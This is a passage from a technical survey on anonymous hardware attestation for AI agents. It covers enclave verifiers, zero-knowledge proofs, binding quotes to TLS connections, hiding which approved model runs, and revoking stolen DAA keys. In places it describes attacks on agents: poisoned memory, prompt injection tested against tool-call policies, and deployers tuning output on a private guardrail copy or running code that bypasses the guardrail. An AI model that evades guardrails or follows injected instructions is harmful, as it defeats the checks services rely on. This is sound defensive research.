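Attaching the certificates keeps the chip hidden from the vendor, which would learn which chip it was if the enclave fetched them itself. The enclave's operator still sees the network address and time of each request.

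The deployer also has to know what the enclave's program does with the quote, since even an attested verifier such as NVIDIA's may collect device identities. The program should therefore be open source, and anyone should be able to rebuild it and get the same measurement as the one in the enclave's quote. Every update changes that measurement, so services and deployers have to approve each new version.

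Someone who breaks into the enclave, for example through a physical attack, can sign false results and read any quotes that arrive afterwards. Earlier quotes stay secret if the enclave erased them.

#### Vordr

*Vordr* (Koirala, Vuong and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to give the public anonymous evidence about a confidential virtual machine. It is intended for services such as a language-model API, whose users want to know what software handles their data. The enclave, called the "Warden Enclave", has exclusive administrative control of the virtual machine, so neither the virtual machine's owner nor the cloud provider can change it directly. The owner can still install updates, but these leave a trail that users can audit.

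The enclave tracks a log in which the Linux kernel records measurements of software as the machine runs. It then serves time-limited quotes that users can't link to a platform. It can cache these quotes, so thousands of users don't each trigger a new one. Since the kernel only adds to the log, the enclave can process just the new entries each time. Koirala and colleagues report that their system speeds up runtime monitoring by up to 60.8 times compared with earlier methods. That figure measures the monitoring and doesn't isolate the overhead of anonymity.

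Vordr would help with boot-time quotes going stale when software changes. It also addresses attacks in which someone places a virtual machine on the same server as the target. Such attacks would presumably be easier if quotes identified the server.

When an agent visits a service, its cached quote can't contain a challenge that the service picks later, so the service would have to rely on the time limit and tie the quote to the connection in another way. Any design with one enclave per virtual machine must also avoid giving each enclave its own permanent signing key, because services could track that key as easily as a chip ID.

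### A zero-knowledge proof

The third route does without an intermediary. The agent keeps its quote and proves that it has a valid one:

1. The service sends a challenge and publishes its rules, including the vendor root certificates, minimum firmware levels and measurements it accepts.
2. The agent's virtual machine obtains an ordinary quote over the challenge and its connection key.
3. A program in the virtual machine generates a proof that the quote's signature is valid, that its certificates lead to an accepted root and aren't on the vendor's revocation list, and that the contents satisfy the rules.
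4. The agent sends the proof, the challenge and the connection key. The service checks the proof against its published rules.

Nobody outside the agent's machine sees the quote. The vendor may notice when the agent downloads its certificates, but the agent can do that once, long before any visit. The hardware needs no changes. By contrast, some earlier designs that proved a configuration belonged to a valid set required changes to the TPM specification, according to *Towards a Privacy-preserving Attestation for Virtualized Networks*.

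Producing the proof takes a lot of computation because the prover has to express every step of the check as equations in the proof system's own arithmetic, and ordinary signatures and hashes require many such equations. An error in the equations could let anyone prove possession of a quote that doesn't exist, without the service detecting it. A thief with one real attestation key could also make valid proofs without revealing which machine the key came from.

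#### Counting machines without identifying them

If a proof hides which machine made it, the service can't tell whether that machine has already visited many times. DAA solves this problem with pseudonyms. Hashing the PPID with the service's name and proving that the result is correct wouldn't make a private pseudonym here, because the PPID isn't secret. Intel or a cloud provider could compute the hash for every PPID it knows and find the machine.

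On AMD hardware, a virtual machine can request a secret derived from the VCEK from the firmware, and this secret could replace the DAA secret. The approved software would have to fix every input to the derivation. Otherwise the deployer could get a new pseudonym for every visit, for example by changing the host's launch data. The software would also have to use the VCEK rather than a VLEK, because secrets derived from a VLEK may be the same on many machines. This scheme might not hide the pseudonym from AMD, which must hold some secret of each chip to encrypt VLEKs for it.

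#### PIRANHAS

Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues, in *PIRANHAS*, built and timed a system that anonymises attestations with zk-SNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check. They designed it for groups of small connected devices:

1. The manufacturer puts a symmetric key in the device's trusted component. It computes the device's correct responses to a large set of future challenges in advance, compresses commitments to them into one value and signs that value.
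2. Someone publishes a new challenge on a public board.
3. The trusted component computes its response. The device proves that the response matches one of the commitments, without revealing the signed value.
4. The device adds a tag computed from the challenge. Two proofs from one device for the same challenge have the same tag, while its tags for different challenges don't link.

The tag works like a DAA pseudonym whose basename is the challenge.

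On an ordinary laptop, generating a proof took 305 milliseconds and checking it took 30. A device can also merge its neighbours' proofs with its own in 356 milliseconds, after two seconds of preparation, and a verifier can check the combined proof in 2.7 milliseconds. The verifier learns how many devices took part but not which ones. Combined proofs might be useful to an operator with a large fleet of agents.

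These times are encouraging, but they don't apply to TDX or SEV-SNP quotes. PIRANHAS has the manufacturer prepare the responses, which avoids checking a vendor's signature on each quote. The responses depend on the device's software state, so a machine whose software changes would need new ones. This approach suits a sensor better than an agent that gets a new model every few months.

#### The Prove-Transform-Verify draft

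*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) is designed specifically for AI agents. The agent generates a proof and sends it through a "Federation Hub" that keeps a shared audit log, and a verifier checks it. The draft gives a median proof time of 187 milliseconds over 10,000 runs, a verification time of less than 5 milliseconds, and a proof size of less than 300 bytes. The draft expired on 2 October 2026.

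A designer shouldn't rely on the 187-millisecond figure without reproducing it. Proof time depends mostly on how much computation the proof covers, and the draft doesn't define that computation or specify the hardware beyond "commodity edge hardware". According to the draft, the proof shows that an agent executed its task correctly on an authorised model. Proving every step of a large language model's computation would take far longer than proving one signature check.

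The test data is another reason for caution. The sample model hash is almost certainly invented, because its first 32 hexadecimal digits match those of the SHA-256 hash of an empty file and the rest differ, which practically never happens by chance. The draft also requires TPMs to replace their endorsement keys every 90 days, although those keys are meant to be permanent.

The protocol wouldn't give a deployer anonymity even if the timing were right. The sample request includes an identifier for the agent, its region (Bavaria) and the model hash, all unencrypted. The hub also has to log every step, so it would accumulate a permanent record of the agent's activity.

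### Proving the location

Rezabek and colleagues want quotes to reveal the machine's location, which current quotes leave out. TDX and SEV-SNP aren't designed to withstand tampering with a running server, and the equipment for some such attacks costs less than $1,000. A deployer with a server at home might therefore break into it and still produce valid quotes. They propose treating cloud data centres as neutral guardians, since a provider caught attacking its own servers would probably lose more than it gained.

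Their protocol links a TDX quote to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. The strongest version, for a customer who rents a whole server, works as follows:

1. As the server starts, it records measurements of the hypervisor and virtual TPM in its physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key's public half in its TDX quote.
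4. The verifier receives quotes from both sources. It checks that the TPM's certificate comes from an accepted provider, that the hash matches and that the two sets of measurements agree.

The hash prevents a "mix-and-match" attack, in which a deployer runs the virtual machine at home and forwards the TPM requests to a server in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors. For ordinary rented virtual machines, the result depends more on the provider's honesty, because the provider runs the virtual TPM. SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurement registers the protocol needs.

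This makes the privacy problem worse, because the verifier now sees a TPM certificate as well as the PPID, and the virtual TPM's certificates often contain the cloud region and availability zone. The paper suggests two remedies but does not implement either.

The simpler option is to compare the two quotes inside the confidential virtual machine and release only a yes or no. This hides the region, but the verifier needs an ordinary TDX quote to trust the answer, and that quote still contains the PPID.

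The other remedy is a set-membership proof. A provider could build a Merkle tree from its servers' PPIDs by hashing each one and repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until a single value remains. To show that a PPID is on a list of a million, a prover needs only about 20 hashes. If the agent does this in zero knowledge, and also proves that its two quotes agree, the service learns that the machine belongs to an approved provider but not which machine it is. A single tree for several providers would also hide which of them owns the machine.

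Rezabek and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be persuading providers to publish the necessary data. A public list of PPIDs would also let anyone who receives an ordinary quote look up the provider. It would be better to publish only the final value and give each customer the 20 hashes for its own server. Services would then have to make sure that the provider uses the same tree for everyone, since a tree with only one real server would identify that server, just as a group public key with one member would identify that member.

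Deployers with their own servers would fail the location check. The paper suggests that an authority could vouch for machines outside the cloud if they have tamper-evident cases and intrusion records. This would probably be too expensive for small deployers.

### Choosing a route

A designer who needs something working soon should probably start with a trusted verifier and move it into an enclave once its code is stable. A zero-knowledge proof offers the best privacy on this hardware, but someone first has to build and audit a prover for the exact quote format.

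The confidential virtual machine could also combine a quote with DAA. It would generate a DAA secret in its protected memory and show an issuer its full quote once, at enrolment. After that, it could sign anonymously without an intermediary. The credential would describe the machine as it was at enrolment, so it should expire within days, and services would have to trust the enrolled software to report later changes accurately. This approach would not need a TPM that supports DAA, but it would still need an issuer.

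| Option | Who can identify the machine | Main cost | After a compromise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider-level key | Cloud provider; services can link visits by report ID | Almost none | One stolen key imitates many machines | Hiding the chip when linkable visits are acceptable |
| Trusted verifier | Verifier, and NVIDIA if it checks the GPU | One extra exchange | False results until services reject the key; leaked logs expose past visits | Systems that need to work soon |
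| Attested enclave | Nobody by design, though its host sees addresses and times | Auditing and approving every code update | False results and exposure of new quotes | Deployers who distrust every operator |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody who sees only the proof | A custom prover; 305 ms per proof in PIRANHAS, on simpler evidence | A flaw in the prover's equations allows undetectable forgeries | Strong privacy needs and a budget for auditing |
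| Native DAA in a TPM | Issuer, at enrolment only | Finding an issuer and a suitable chip; 144 ms per signature on one TPM | A stolen chip secret works until somebody publishes it; a stolen issuer key forces everyone to enrol again | Deployers with their own servers and a willing issuer |

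## Tying the approved model to the anonymous proof

A DAA signature shows that a genuine chip signed a message. It doesn't show which model was running on the machine, or whether any model was. Measured boot can fill this gap only if someone extends it from the operating system to the model, and not every deployment does so, as Sokolov points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026). For an agent that runs its own model, the complete chain looks like this:

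1. The hardware measures the firmware and kernel, and the kernel measures the inference server, which is the program that runs the model.
2. The inference server copies the weights into protected memory, along with any adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model). It hashes them there and records the result.
3. A launcher hashes the agent program, its system prompt, its list of tools and its policy, meaning the rules on what it may do.
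4. The agent's software connects to the service and puts a value unique to that connection into the quote, next to the service's challenge.
5. The chip signs the quote with DAA, or the machine makes an ordinary quote and hides its platform certificates afterwards.

A service can trust the model's hash only because it has already checked the program that computed it. If the inference server has an undocumented command for loading a second model, the service can't rely on any later hash to identify the model in use.

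In the second step, the server has to load the weights before it hashes them, because whoever controls the host also controls the disk and could otherwise swap the file between the hashing and the loading. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring data only after it is inside a TDX virtual machine. Its evidence for a single answer covers the prompt, the weights, the tokenizer (which turns text into the numbers a model takes as input), the answer and the GPU's attestation token, and its evidence for a conversation also covers the history.

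In one test, hashing a model with eight billion parameters, about 15 GB, took 27 seconds. Hashing and attestation together roughly tripled the total time for a single prompt, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. Over a session of 50 prompts, hashing took about 11% of the time. At the same speed, a model ten times as large would take four and a half minutes to hash, so a server should hash its model once after loading it and then keep the model in protected memory.

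Sokolov tested the rest of the chain on a small scale, using a TPM simulated in software. The test verifier detected a change in the model's measurement and rejected an old quote sent in reply to a new challenge. The measurement was a made-up digest, not a hash of a real model.

### Omega's layered measurements

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the system that comes closest to the full chain. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU for the models. It gives a small monitor the highest processor privilege level, the software that manages the agents a lower one, and the agents and models the lowest, so a malicious agent shouldn't be able to alter the components that measure it.

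Omega measures in layers so that the slow parts happen only once:

1. At startup, the processor measures the monitor, which contains a virtual TPM. The virtual TPM records the firmware and the management software, and the boot continues only if both match their expected values. Omega then checks the GPU's attestation and opens an encrypted channel to it.
2. When a user first connects, they send a random challenge. Omega generates a key pair and requests a hardware report that contains the challenge, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the new public key. The user checks all this and then uses the public key to set up encryption.
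3. When an application first runs, Omega measures the model, the adapters, the agent's code and the agent's policy. It keeps the results in protected memory.
4. For each task, Omega measures only the input, the user's own policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new challenge.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. Attestation therefore takes almost 26 seconds for the first task and about 0.2 seconds for each later one. The 144 milliseconds that Yang and colleagues needed for a DAA signature is small compared with the first task's total.

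The prototype lacks the design's isolation between privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues evaluated it without trusted boot. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes. They also checked the protocol with an automated prover, assuming that the hardware's reports are sound. The prototype provides useful timings, but it doesn't show that the design stops a hostile agent from tampering with its own measurements.

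Omega proves all this to the user who submits a task, but an agent that visits someone else's service has to prove it to that service. The design seems easy to adapt because Omega's agents have no direct network access, so the management software could hold the private key for the outgoing connection and put the service's challenge into the report. The deployer would still have to hide the AMD certificates.

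### A standard claim for the model's hash

Services also need a common format for model hashes. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes one as an extension of the IETF's standard token for attestation claims. The claim `ai-model-hash` contains the name of a hash algorithm and the hash of the model's weights and architecture. An agent with several models lists each in its own submodule, and by default the verifier rejects the whole token if one submodule fails. The software that isolates the agent reports the hash, so the verifier doesn't rely on the agent's own report.

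The hash works only if everyone saves the model the same way, because identical weights in two file formats have different hashes. The draft calls for a canonical format but doesn't define one. It also has no claim for adapters, and mentions system prompts only as a possible later addition.

The draft is a poor starting point for privacy. Its sample tokens contain a permanent device identifier, and another claim identifies the agent's owner. Its security and privacy considerations sections are empty. A designer who wants anonymity could adopt the model hash but omit both identifiers and the list of web addresses the agent may call, since that list could easily be unique to one deployer. The draft was an individual submission and expired on 27 August 2026.

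### Binding the quote to the connection

The quote must contain a value specific to one connection. Otherwise, a server running an unapproved model could relay the challenge it receives to an approved machine and present that machine's quote as its own.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, has a suitable tool. Its exporter function lets the two ends of a connection derive a shared value from the connection's secrets, and an outsider can't compute it. A proposal that Usama and Tiru (2026) presented to the IETF uses it as follows:

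E = TLS-Exporter("attestationRD", challenge, length)

report data = H(public key ‖ E)

The machine's attestation key then signs the report data together with the machine's state.

Suppose the cheap server connects to the service, and both ends derive the value E₁. The cheap server passes the challenge to the approved machine over a second connection, where the exporter gives E₂. The approved machine's software puts E₂ in its quote, but the service expects E₁, so the check fails. The check works only if the measured software computes E from its own connection. If the software accepted a value from outside, the cheap server could send it E₁ and pass the check.

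The timing of the attestation also matters. Many designs attest during the handshake that sets up the connection, before its final secrets exist. Sardar (2026) lists several ways of binding a quote at that stage, including the challenge combined with the server's public key, and reports that all the example implementations were open to relaying, including one from Meta that had passed an extensive security review. A draft posted at the IETF (2026) describes a formal proof that all the candidate methods were insecure, and suggests that attestation during the handshake may never bind strongly to the data sent afterwards. The vulnerability received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake. *TEE Anchor* (2026) rates designs that put the server's certificate in the quote as robust and only those with a bare nonce as weak, but Sardar's results suggest that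 the first rating is too generous.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that keeps attestation alongside the handshake and withholds all confidential data until attestation succeeds. The quote contains a hash of the temporary public key that the server generates for one connection. The software that requests the quote accepts only keys it has observed in use on a live local connection, so an outsider can't submit a different key. The security argument depends on the matching private key never leaving the protected machine.

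If a quote endorses a key that the machine reuses for months, anyone who copies the key can pose as the machine from ordinary hardware for as long as the evidence remains acceptable. Using a new key for each connection limits the damage from a copied key to that one connection.

Most of this work protects people who connect to an attested server, but an agent is usually the client. Gu and colleagues handle this case by adding a second hash of the client's temporary key and a label for its role. The label stops anyone from passing off a server's evidence as a client's.

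*PRA-TLS* (2026) is designed for clients. A protected application receives the challenge and passes it to the software that produces the evidence. A protected component there encrypts the challenge with a key derived from its machine's hardware, and the application tries to decrypt the result with its own key. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. This could suit an anonymous agent, since the comparison happens inside the machine and doesn't require identifying the machine to the service.

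None of these methods prevents a diversion attack by someone who has extracted an attestation key. The formal analysis in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found that Intel's own protocol for attested TLS was open to diversion. An anonymous agent can't include the hardware identifier that would expose the attack, so it needs another defence against stolen keys.

### When another company runs the model

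Many agents send prompts to a model provider over the internet and act on the answers. The agent's machine can attest the program that sends the prompts, but it has no model weights to hash.

For this case, Messous suggests that the token include a model identifier, which the verifier compares with a statement from the provider. A match shows that the provider vouches for a model of that name, but not that the model answered this agent's prompts.

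Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) offer somewhat better evidence in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran an agent in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and had it call OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an external interface. The measured program specifies which interfaces the agent calls and how. It can also require the provider's own TLS certificate, so that nobody can redirect the calls. A service that checks the program can then confirm that the prompts went to the provider with a request for a particular model. The service must still trust that the provider used that model to reply, because the provider could substitute a cheaper version without anyone noticing.

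Closing this gap requires an attestation from the provider:

1. The provider runs its inference server in a confidential virtual machine. The server hashes the weights it has loaded and puts the hash in a quote, with the public key for its connection to the agent.
2. The agent's measured program checks this quote against the approved-model set. It sends no prompt if the check fails.
3. The agent's own quote shows the service that a program with this check is running.

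The service then only has to check the agent's quote, and the provider's evidence can stay on the agent's machine. Parts of this design already exist. Gu and colleagues describe how Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Alibaba Cloud's confidential model service encrypt requests to keys authenticated by attestation. But both are designed to keep users' prompts secret, so a designer would have to check whether the evidence also identifies the weights.

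Thousands of customers share the same build of a hosted model, so its hash hardly narrows down who is calling. But the provider knows which account sent each prompt and when, and could match its records with the service's to identify the caller. The prompts may make the matching easy.

An agent depends on its memory stores and tools as well as its model. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, warns that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect those around it. The survey found no established framework that secures an agent end to end. A poisoned memory store can misdirect an agent even when its model and code are both approved, so a service should ask what lies outside the measured boundary.

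### How exact measurements undo anonymity

The more precisely a quote describes an agent, the fewer machines could have produced it. Suppose an issuer has enrolled 40,000 servers, spread evenly across every combination of 4 hardware types, 5 firmware levels, 20 model builds and 10 agent policies. There are 4 × 5 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 combinations, with 10 servers in each.

| What the service learns | Servers that fit |
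|---|---|
| Only that the server passed | 40,000 |
| The hardware type | 10,000 |
| The firmware level as well | 2,000 |
| The model build as well | 100 |
| The policy as well | 10 |
| The hash of a private adapter or system prompt as well | 1 |

Assuming an even split is also optimistic. If only 1% of the servers (400) run a particular model build, an average of two of them share each combination of hardware, firmware and policy.

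The last row is the worst for anonymity. A private adapter's hash doesn't reveal the adapter, but it is the same at every service and on every visit, so it works as a permanent pseudonym even if the DAA basename changes. Anyone who knows whose adapter it is, such as the contractor who trained it, can identify the deployer. A system prompt can be even easier to trace. If a company fills in its name on a published template, an outsider can hash the template with different company names until one matches.

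Measurement registers can single out a machine even if every component it loads is common. Each new value in a register depends on the previous one, so loading order affects the result. A server that loads the same five adapters as its neighbours, but in a random order, gets one of 120 possible values. The log that accompanies the register also shows models the server loaded earlier and no longer uses. A deployer can avoid both problems by loading components in a fixed order and restarting the virtual machine before changing models.

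The IETF's DAA draft forbids evidence unique to one device, and a single private prompt is enough to break that rule. Deployers can't solve this by giving up customisation, since a customised agent is often what they need.

### Hiding which approved model is running

The simplest remedy is for a trusted verifier or an attested enclave to report to the service only that the agent runs an approved model on approved hardware. In the example, this brings the anonymity set back to 40,000, or fewer if some of those servers would not pass.

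A measured loader could keep the model's identity on the machine. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a similar component that Confidential Containers, an open-source project, already has for ordinary software. The host supplies a policy that lists the permitted programs, and the hardware report contains the policy's hash. A small policy engine inside the virtual machine checks the policy against that hash and starts only the permitted programs. For an agent, the policy would list approved models. The loader would hash a model's weights, check the hash against the list and load only approved models. It would not record which model it loaded, so every machine with the same loader and list would report the same measurements.

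In the example, hiding the model build this way raises the number of servers that could have produced the proof from 10 to 200. Hiding the policy too raises it to 2,000. The service has to trust the loader's code, but one public program is much easier to inspect than every deployer's setup.

#### A Merkle tree of approved models

A Merkle tree shortens the list to a single value, called the root. Suppose four approved models have the hashes 12, 25, 40 and 7. As a toy method of combining two hashes x and y, take 3x + 5y modulo 101:

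- Combining 12 and 25 gives 161, which leaves 60.
- Combining 40 and 7 gives 155, which leaves 54.
- Combining 60 and 54 gives 450, which leaves 46. This is the root.

An agent whose model has the hash 25 needs only the neighbouring values 12 and 54 to show that the model is approved. It combines 12 with 25 to get 60, then 60 with 54 to get 46. An unapproved model with the hash 26 would give 65 and then 61, which doesn't match 46. Real trees use a cryptographic hash function, because anyone could work backwards through the function in this example to find a false path. With 20 models, a proof needs at most five neighbouring values.

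An agent that showed this calculation openly would reveal its model. A zero-knowledge proof can hide everything except the root. It has to establish both that the hidden hash leads to the root and that the same hash appears in a valid quote for this connection. Without the second part, the proof would show only that an approved model exists, which anyone with the list already knows.

A measured loader can use the same tree without a zero-knowledge proof. It needs only the root, because the deployer supplies the neighbouring values with the model. This avoids a more complicated proof but requires trusting the loader's code.

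With either method, a service could still identify the model by changing the list. Suppose it recognises a returning agent by its pseudonym and offers a list with only half of the 20 models. Whether the agent succeeds shows which half its model is in, and about five such visits identify it. Hosts should therefore refuse very short lists and any list that isn't published for everyone. Services need to reject old roots, or an agent could keep using a model that has been removed from the list.

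### Private models and attested audits

A public list can't easily accommodate a deployer's private adapter, because somebody has to decide that the adapter is acceptable, and a hash alone doesn't help with that decision. Imamura recounts that Sadeghi and Stüble made this point about software in general in 2004. They proposed property-based attestation, which proves that a configuration has a given property without revealing the configuration.

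A 2006 protocol relied on a trusted party to inspect configurations and certify their properties. A 2008 protocol removed the need for that party by having both sides agree on a list of acceptable configurations and having the machine prove that its own is on the list. Imamura objects that someone still has to inspect each configuration before it goes on the list, which the owner of a proprietary program won't allow.

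Imamura's proposal, attestable audit, has a program in a trusted execution environment do the inspection:

1. The owner gives the private material to an open-source auditing program that runs in protected hardware.
2. The program hashes the material, runs a fixed set of tests and obtains a hardware report that covers the hash, the test settings and the results.
3. The owner sends this certificate to the verifier, but not the material.
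4. When the deployed machine attests itself, the verifier checks that the measurement matches the hash in the certificate.

For compiled software, a second attested program links the hash of the source code to the measurement of the compiled program. Model weights don't need this step. Imamura gives the example of a proprietary language model running behind an open-source server. The certificate might contain the model's score on a test of resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads). The owner can use one certificate for any number of deployments.

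Imamura's prototype only runs a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave, and it covers only the production of certificates. Chantasantitam and colleagues provide better evidence for models. They attested a standard knowledge benchmark on TDX and an H100, and the run took 7.9 minutes with the test questions in protected memory, instead of 7.7. They also produced evidence that a fine-tuned model came from a particular base model and dataset, which took less than 3% more time. An owner could combine such proofs to show that a private adapter builds on an approved model and still scores well.

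Owners can choose which certificates to show, so they can repeat a randomised test and hide the failures. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs. Imamura therefore recommends that verifiers prescribe the audit settings, which for a randomised test should include the random seed. Imamura also suggests that a neutral cloud provider host the auditing hardware, because an owner with physical access to it could extract its attestation key and forge certificates.

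An attestable audit protects the model's content but not its deployer's anonymity, because the verifier still sees the model's hash, and a private adapter's hash belongs to one deployer. Combining the audit with the measured loader would fix this. The loader would accept any model with a suitable certificate, without revealing the certificate. The service would learn only that the agent runs some model with, say, a score of at least 80. In the example, the private adapter would then no longer distinguish its deployer from the other servers that pass.

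### What an attested model shows about behaviour

Even if every check succeeds, the service learns only which model is running or how it did on certain tests. It also can't easily confirm an individual answer, because most models generate text partly at random. As Sokolov notes, a third party who runs the same model on the same input may get a different output.

Jin and colleagues tried to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular guardrail, a filter that looks for unsafe or false output. This is closer to proving how the agent behaves. They put the open-source guardrail in a measured program and loaded the private agent into it afterwards. This also helps privacy, because every deployer who uses the same guardrail program has the same measurement, whatever their system prompts contain.

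Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and verification detected every change. Generating an answer took 25% to 38% longer with the enclave than without it, and the attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour because the enclave needs far more memory.

But the guardrails were unreliable. The content filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of false answers. So an agent can present a valid proof for an answer that a better filter would have stopped. A malicious deployer can also practise on a private copy of the guardrail until harmful output gets through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety.

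Their setup has two further gaps. First, the enclave doesn't measure the private agent, which might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompt text, not code, from the deployer. Second, the experiment ran Llama Guard through another company's online service, so the attestation showed that the program had requested Llama Guard's verdict, but not that Llama Guard had supplied it.

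Fixed rules are easier to rely on than a filter that is itself a model. Omega checks each of an agent's tool calls, outside the agent's control, against a written policy, such as a rule that the agent may buy an item only once. In tests with five kinds of attack, between 90% and 100% of attempts succeeded without a policy and none succeeded with one, although for one kind the user had to confirm the action. The policy only partly restored the agent's usefulness. With the largest model tested, the agent made the right tool call 99% of the time in normal conditions, 71% under attack without the policy, and 81% under attack with it.

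A service worried about a specific harm, such as duplicate payments, learns more from an attested policy than from an attested model, because it can read the rule and know that measured code enforces it. Services would have to agree on a few standard policies to keep agents anonymous, since a policy written for one deployer identifies that deployer, just as a private adapter does.

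## Handling stolen attestation keys

Anyone who extracts an attestation key can use it on an ordinary computer to sign any measurements they like. This is a problem for identifiable quotes too, but verifiers of those quotes have a chance of noticing the theft. If a thief takes the certified key from an Intel server and forges quotes for 1,000 agents, all of them appear to run on one processor, because Intel signed the certificate and the thief can't change the PPID in it. A verifier that keeps records can spot this, and Intel can revoke the certificate.

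If the thief steals a DAA key instead, the 1,000 agents look like 1,000 members of the group. Nobody can tell that they share a key, and the signatures contain no certificate to revoke. Verifiers can test for keys known to be stolen, count how often each machine appears, or require every signer to prove it isn't on a ban list. As a last resort, the issuer can replace the whole group's key.

### Testing for published keys

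According to Brickell and Li's *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, testing a signature against a list of published secrets requires one exponentiation per secret from the verifier and no extra work from the signer. With a fixed basename, the verifier can compute the stolen keys' pseudonyms once and then look up each new signature's pseudonym among them. With random bases, it has to repeat the calculation for every signature. At 10,000 exponentiations a second, checking one signature against a list of 100,000 keys would take ten seconds.

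The verifier can also test stored signatures against a newer list, which lets a service find the thief's earlier visits but also reveals every visit the chip's owner made before the theft. Brickell and Li chose this deliberately to penalise the revoked device, which seems harsh on a deployer whose server someone broke into.

The list offers no protection if the thief keeps the key private. Brickell and Li give the example of an attacker who uses a stolen EPID key to obtain a content protection key, then builds the content key into software for copying films. Investigators can extract the content key from the software, but not the EPID key, which was never in it. In *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, Jeudy and Sanders (2026) write that it is very unclear how anyone would fill such a list in practice, since only the device holds its secret. Researchers who extract a key may report it,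 but a criminal who sells forged attestations has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

### Counting visits under a fixed basename

A service that keeps the same basename for a day can detect heavy use of a key even if the key isn't on any revocation list. If a service allows each machine 200 connections a day, a thief who wants 10,000 false connections a day needs 50 stolen keys.

The thief can get around this limit by visiting 50 services and making 200 connections to each. Each service uses its own basename, so the services can't tell that they are all seeing the same key. A basename shared by all 50 would expose the thief, but it would also let the services link every honest agent's visits across services.

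A shorter interval protects honest agents better because less of their history can be linked, but it also renews the thief's allowance more often. A limit of 200 connections an hour permits 4,800 a day. To keep the daily total at 200, the service could allow only about eight an hour, which an honest server could easily exceed when it is busy.

Signing speed can also reveal a copied key. A TPM can sign only a few times a second, so a pseudonym that appears 50 times in one second almost certainly comes from a copied key, though this check will miss a careful thief who signs no faster than a TPM could.

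A service can also ban a pseudonym, though this shuts out the key's honest owner too and lapses when the basename changes.

### Proving that a listed signature isn't yours

EPID adds a way to ban a key that nobody has found. When a service links a signature to abuse, it asks a revocation manager to add that signature to a list. From then on, every signer has to prove that its key didn't make any signature on the list.

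Each EPID signature contains a random base B and the value K = B^f. The list contains the pairs (B₁, K₁), (B₂, K₂) and so on from the banned signatures. A signer proves that it knows a secret f for which

K = B^f, and Kᵢ ≠ Bᵢ^f for every pair on the list

The signer must also prove that its credential certifies the same secret key f. A thief can't complete the proof once one of the stolen key's signatures is on the list, even though the verifier still doesn't know f.

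To prove the inequality, the signer in Brickell and Li's original EPID scheme first raises both Bᵢ and Kᵢ to a fresh random power. Jeudy and Sanders point out that if the signer instead published Bᵢ^f for the verifier to compare with Kᵢ, it would publish the same value every time it used the same list, so anyone could link its visits.

In the toy arithmetic modulo 23, suppose an honest chip has the secret 7 and a stolen key has the secret 4. The list contains the stolen key's pair (3, 12), because 3^4 = 12. The honest signer picks the random power 5 and raises both numbers to it, which gives (13, 18). It then raises 13 to its own secret and gets 9, which doesn't match 18, so it passes. The thief would get 13^4 = 18, which matches, and fail. The signer also has to prove in zero knowledge that it raised both numbers in the pair to the same power, and that the secret it used is the one in its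 credential. Otherwise the thief could pass by presenting a different result.

A forged attestation looks just like a real one, so a service needs some other reason to list a signature, such as finding that a supposedly approved agent broke a rule that its attested software enforces. The ban applies only to later attestations. A verifier can check a stored signature against a newer list of stolen secrets, but not against a newer list of signatures, because the proof covers only the list that the signer received. Listing a signature therefore doesn't reveal the thief's earlier visits.

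#### Using the list against honest agents

A service that controls the revocation list can use it to track people. Suppose it adds Monday's signature from an honest agent to Tuesday's list. Every other machine can prove that it didn't make that signature, so a visitor that fails must be Monday's visitor. Brickell and Li argue that this is better than giving someone the power to open signatures, because a device can see its own signature on the list and know that someone may be tracing it. But refusing to sign at that point may itself identify the agent.

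The lists contain only parts of signatures, so signers can't check that every entry came from a valid signature. Jeudy and Sanders note that a malicious verifier could add malformed entries undetected, and that the original security model avoids this problem by assuming the list manager is honest. An attacker might also get an honest device banned by forging only the part of a signature that goes on the list. The security proof for Jeudy and Sanders's own scheme covers both attacks.

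As with lists of approved models, an agent's host should refuse any revocation list that isn't published for everyone.

#### What the proof costs

In Brickell and Li's scheme, a signature takes four exponentiations when the signature revocation list is empty. Each listed signature adds three for the signer and two for the verifier. In *CACTI* (2020), where an SGX enclave vouches for people so that they can skip CAPTCHAs, the work inside the enclave took about 182 milliseconds, most of it for EPID signing, and verification took 27 milliseconds.

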